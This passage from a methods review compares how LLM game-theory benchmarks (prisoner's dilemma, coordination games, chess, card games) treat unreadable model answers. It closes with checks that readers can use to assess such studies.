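The rules for unreadable answers vary widely, including among three further benchmarks. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analyses a competition with 944 entries from 76 teams, including a three-player prisoner's dilemma. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) tests models on coordination games, and *LLM CHESS* (2025) has them play chess.

| Study | What happens to an unreadable answer |
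|---|---|
| Pechon-Elkins and Chun | Recorded as defection |
| Ye and colleagues | One retry, then recorded as defection |
| Han and colleagues | Up to two retries, then recorded as defection |
| *MINDGAMES* | Replaced with cooperation |
| Shadarevian and colleagues | Replaced with a random legal move |
| *Byzantine Cheap Talk* | One retry, then the round is left out of the results |
| Affonso | The whole match is left out |
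| *LLM CHESS* | Repeated failures end the game |

Three of these studies record unreadable answers as defection, which lowers the measured cooperation rate, while the default in *MINDGAMES* raises it. Substituting a random move avoids a consistent bias towards one option, but still adds a move the model didn't choose. This matters little if such moves are rare, as in the card games of Shadarevian and colleagues, where they made up at most 0.33% of any model's moves.

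Leaving out unreadable answers can also bias the results, because models may give them most often in the hardest situations. Most of Kimi K2's readable answers probably came from the early rounds, so a cooperation rate based on them would be a poor measure of how it plays later. Leaving out whole matches can discard a lot of data. If 1% of answers are unreadable at random, about 18% of ten-round matches between two models will contain at least one unreadable answer.

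When a model's errors can end the game, the result partly measures whether the model can follow the required format. In one set of 76 models in *LLM CHESS*, 54 had games that ended abnormally, and most of the errors that caused this were unreadable answers, not illegal moves. *MINDGAMES* found a related problem in Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles, where players could rise in the rankings because their opponents made errors.

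Retries seem the best first step, since they may recover the model's real choice. Researchers still need to report how often retries fail and under which conditions. Han and colleagues limited defaults to 2% per run, but a low overall share can hide a high share in one condition. Each of their models made 40,000 decisions, including 800 in each language at each payoff scale. Since 800 is 2% of 40,000, every answer in one of these conditions could be a default without the total exceeding the limit. Their records are detailed enough to rule this out only for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had no defaults.

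### Checks for readers

These errors suggest a few checks for anyone reading a study of this kind:

- Look for the share of unreadable answers for each model in each game. Across the prisoner's dilemma of Pechon-Elkins and Chun it was 12.6%, but for Kimi K2 it was 78%.
- Work out how much those answers could change the result. If all of Kimi K2's empty answers counted as defection, its cooperation rate could be at most 22%. If they all counted as cooperation, it would be at least 78%.
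- Check that the token limit leaves room for hidden reasoning. Affonso allowed 16,384 tokens for models that think before answering, 16 times the limit in the faulty benchmark.
- Compare the theoretical benchmark with the printed prompt, including the payoffs and what players know about the ending. Even careful studies contain mismatches. In 12 of the 50 rulebooks that Shadarevian and colleagues gave to models, the text was wrong about when players pay certain costs.
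- Be suspicious of exact zeros, identical scores and perfect matches with theory. In the word game, every model had a rating of exactly 1,500 because the software gave both players the same score, which made every game a draw.
- See whether a complicated measure predicts new games better than a simple average does.
- Count the models behind a correlation. With fewer than five, even a perfect ordering can't pass the usual significance test based on reshuffling the ratings.
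- Check whether the researchers have published the models' raw answers. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o-mini, so nobody can rerun its games, and the false zeros in its bluffing results could be corrected only because the transcripts survived.
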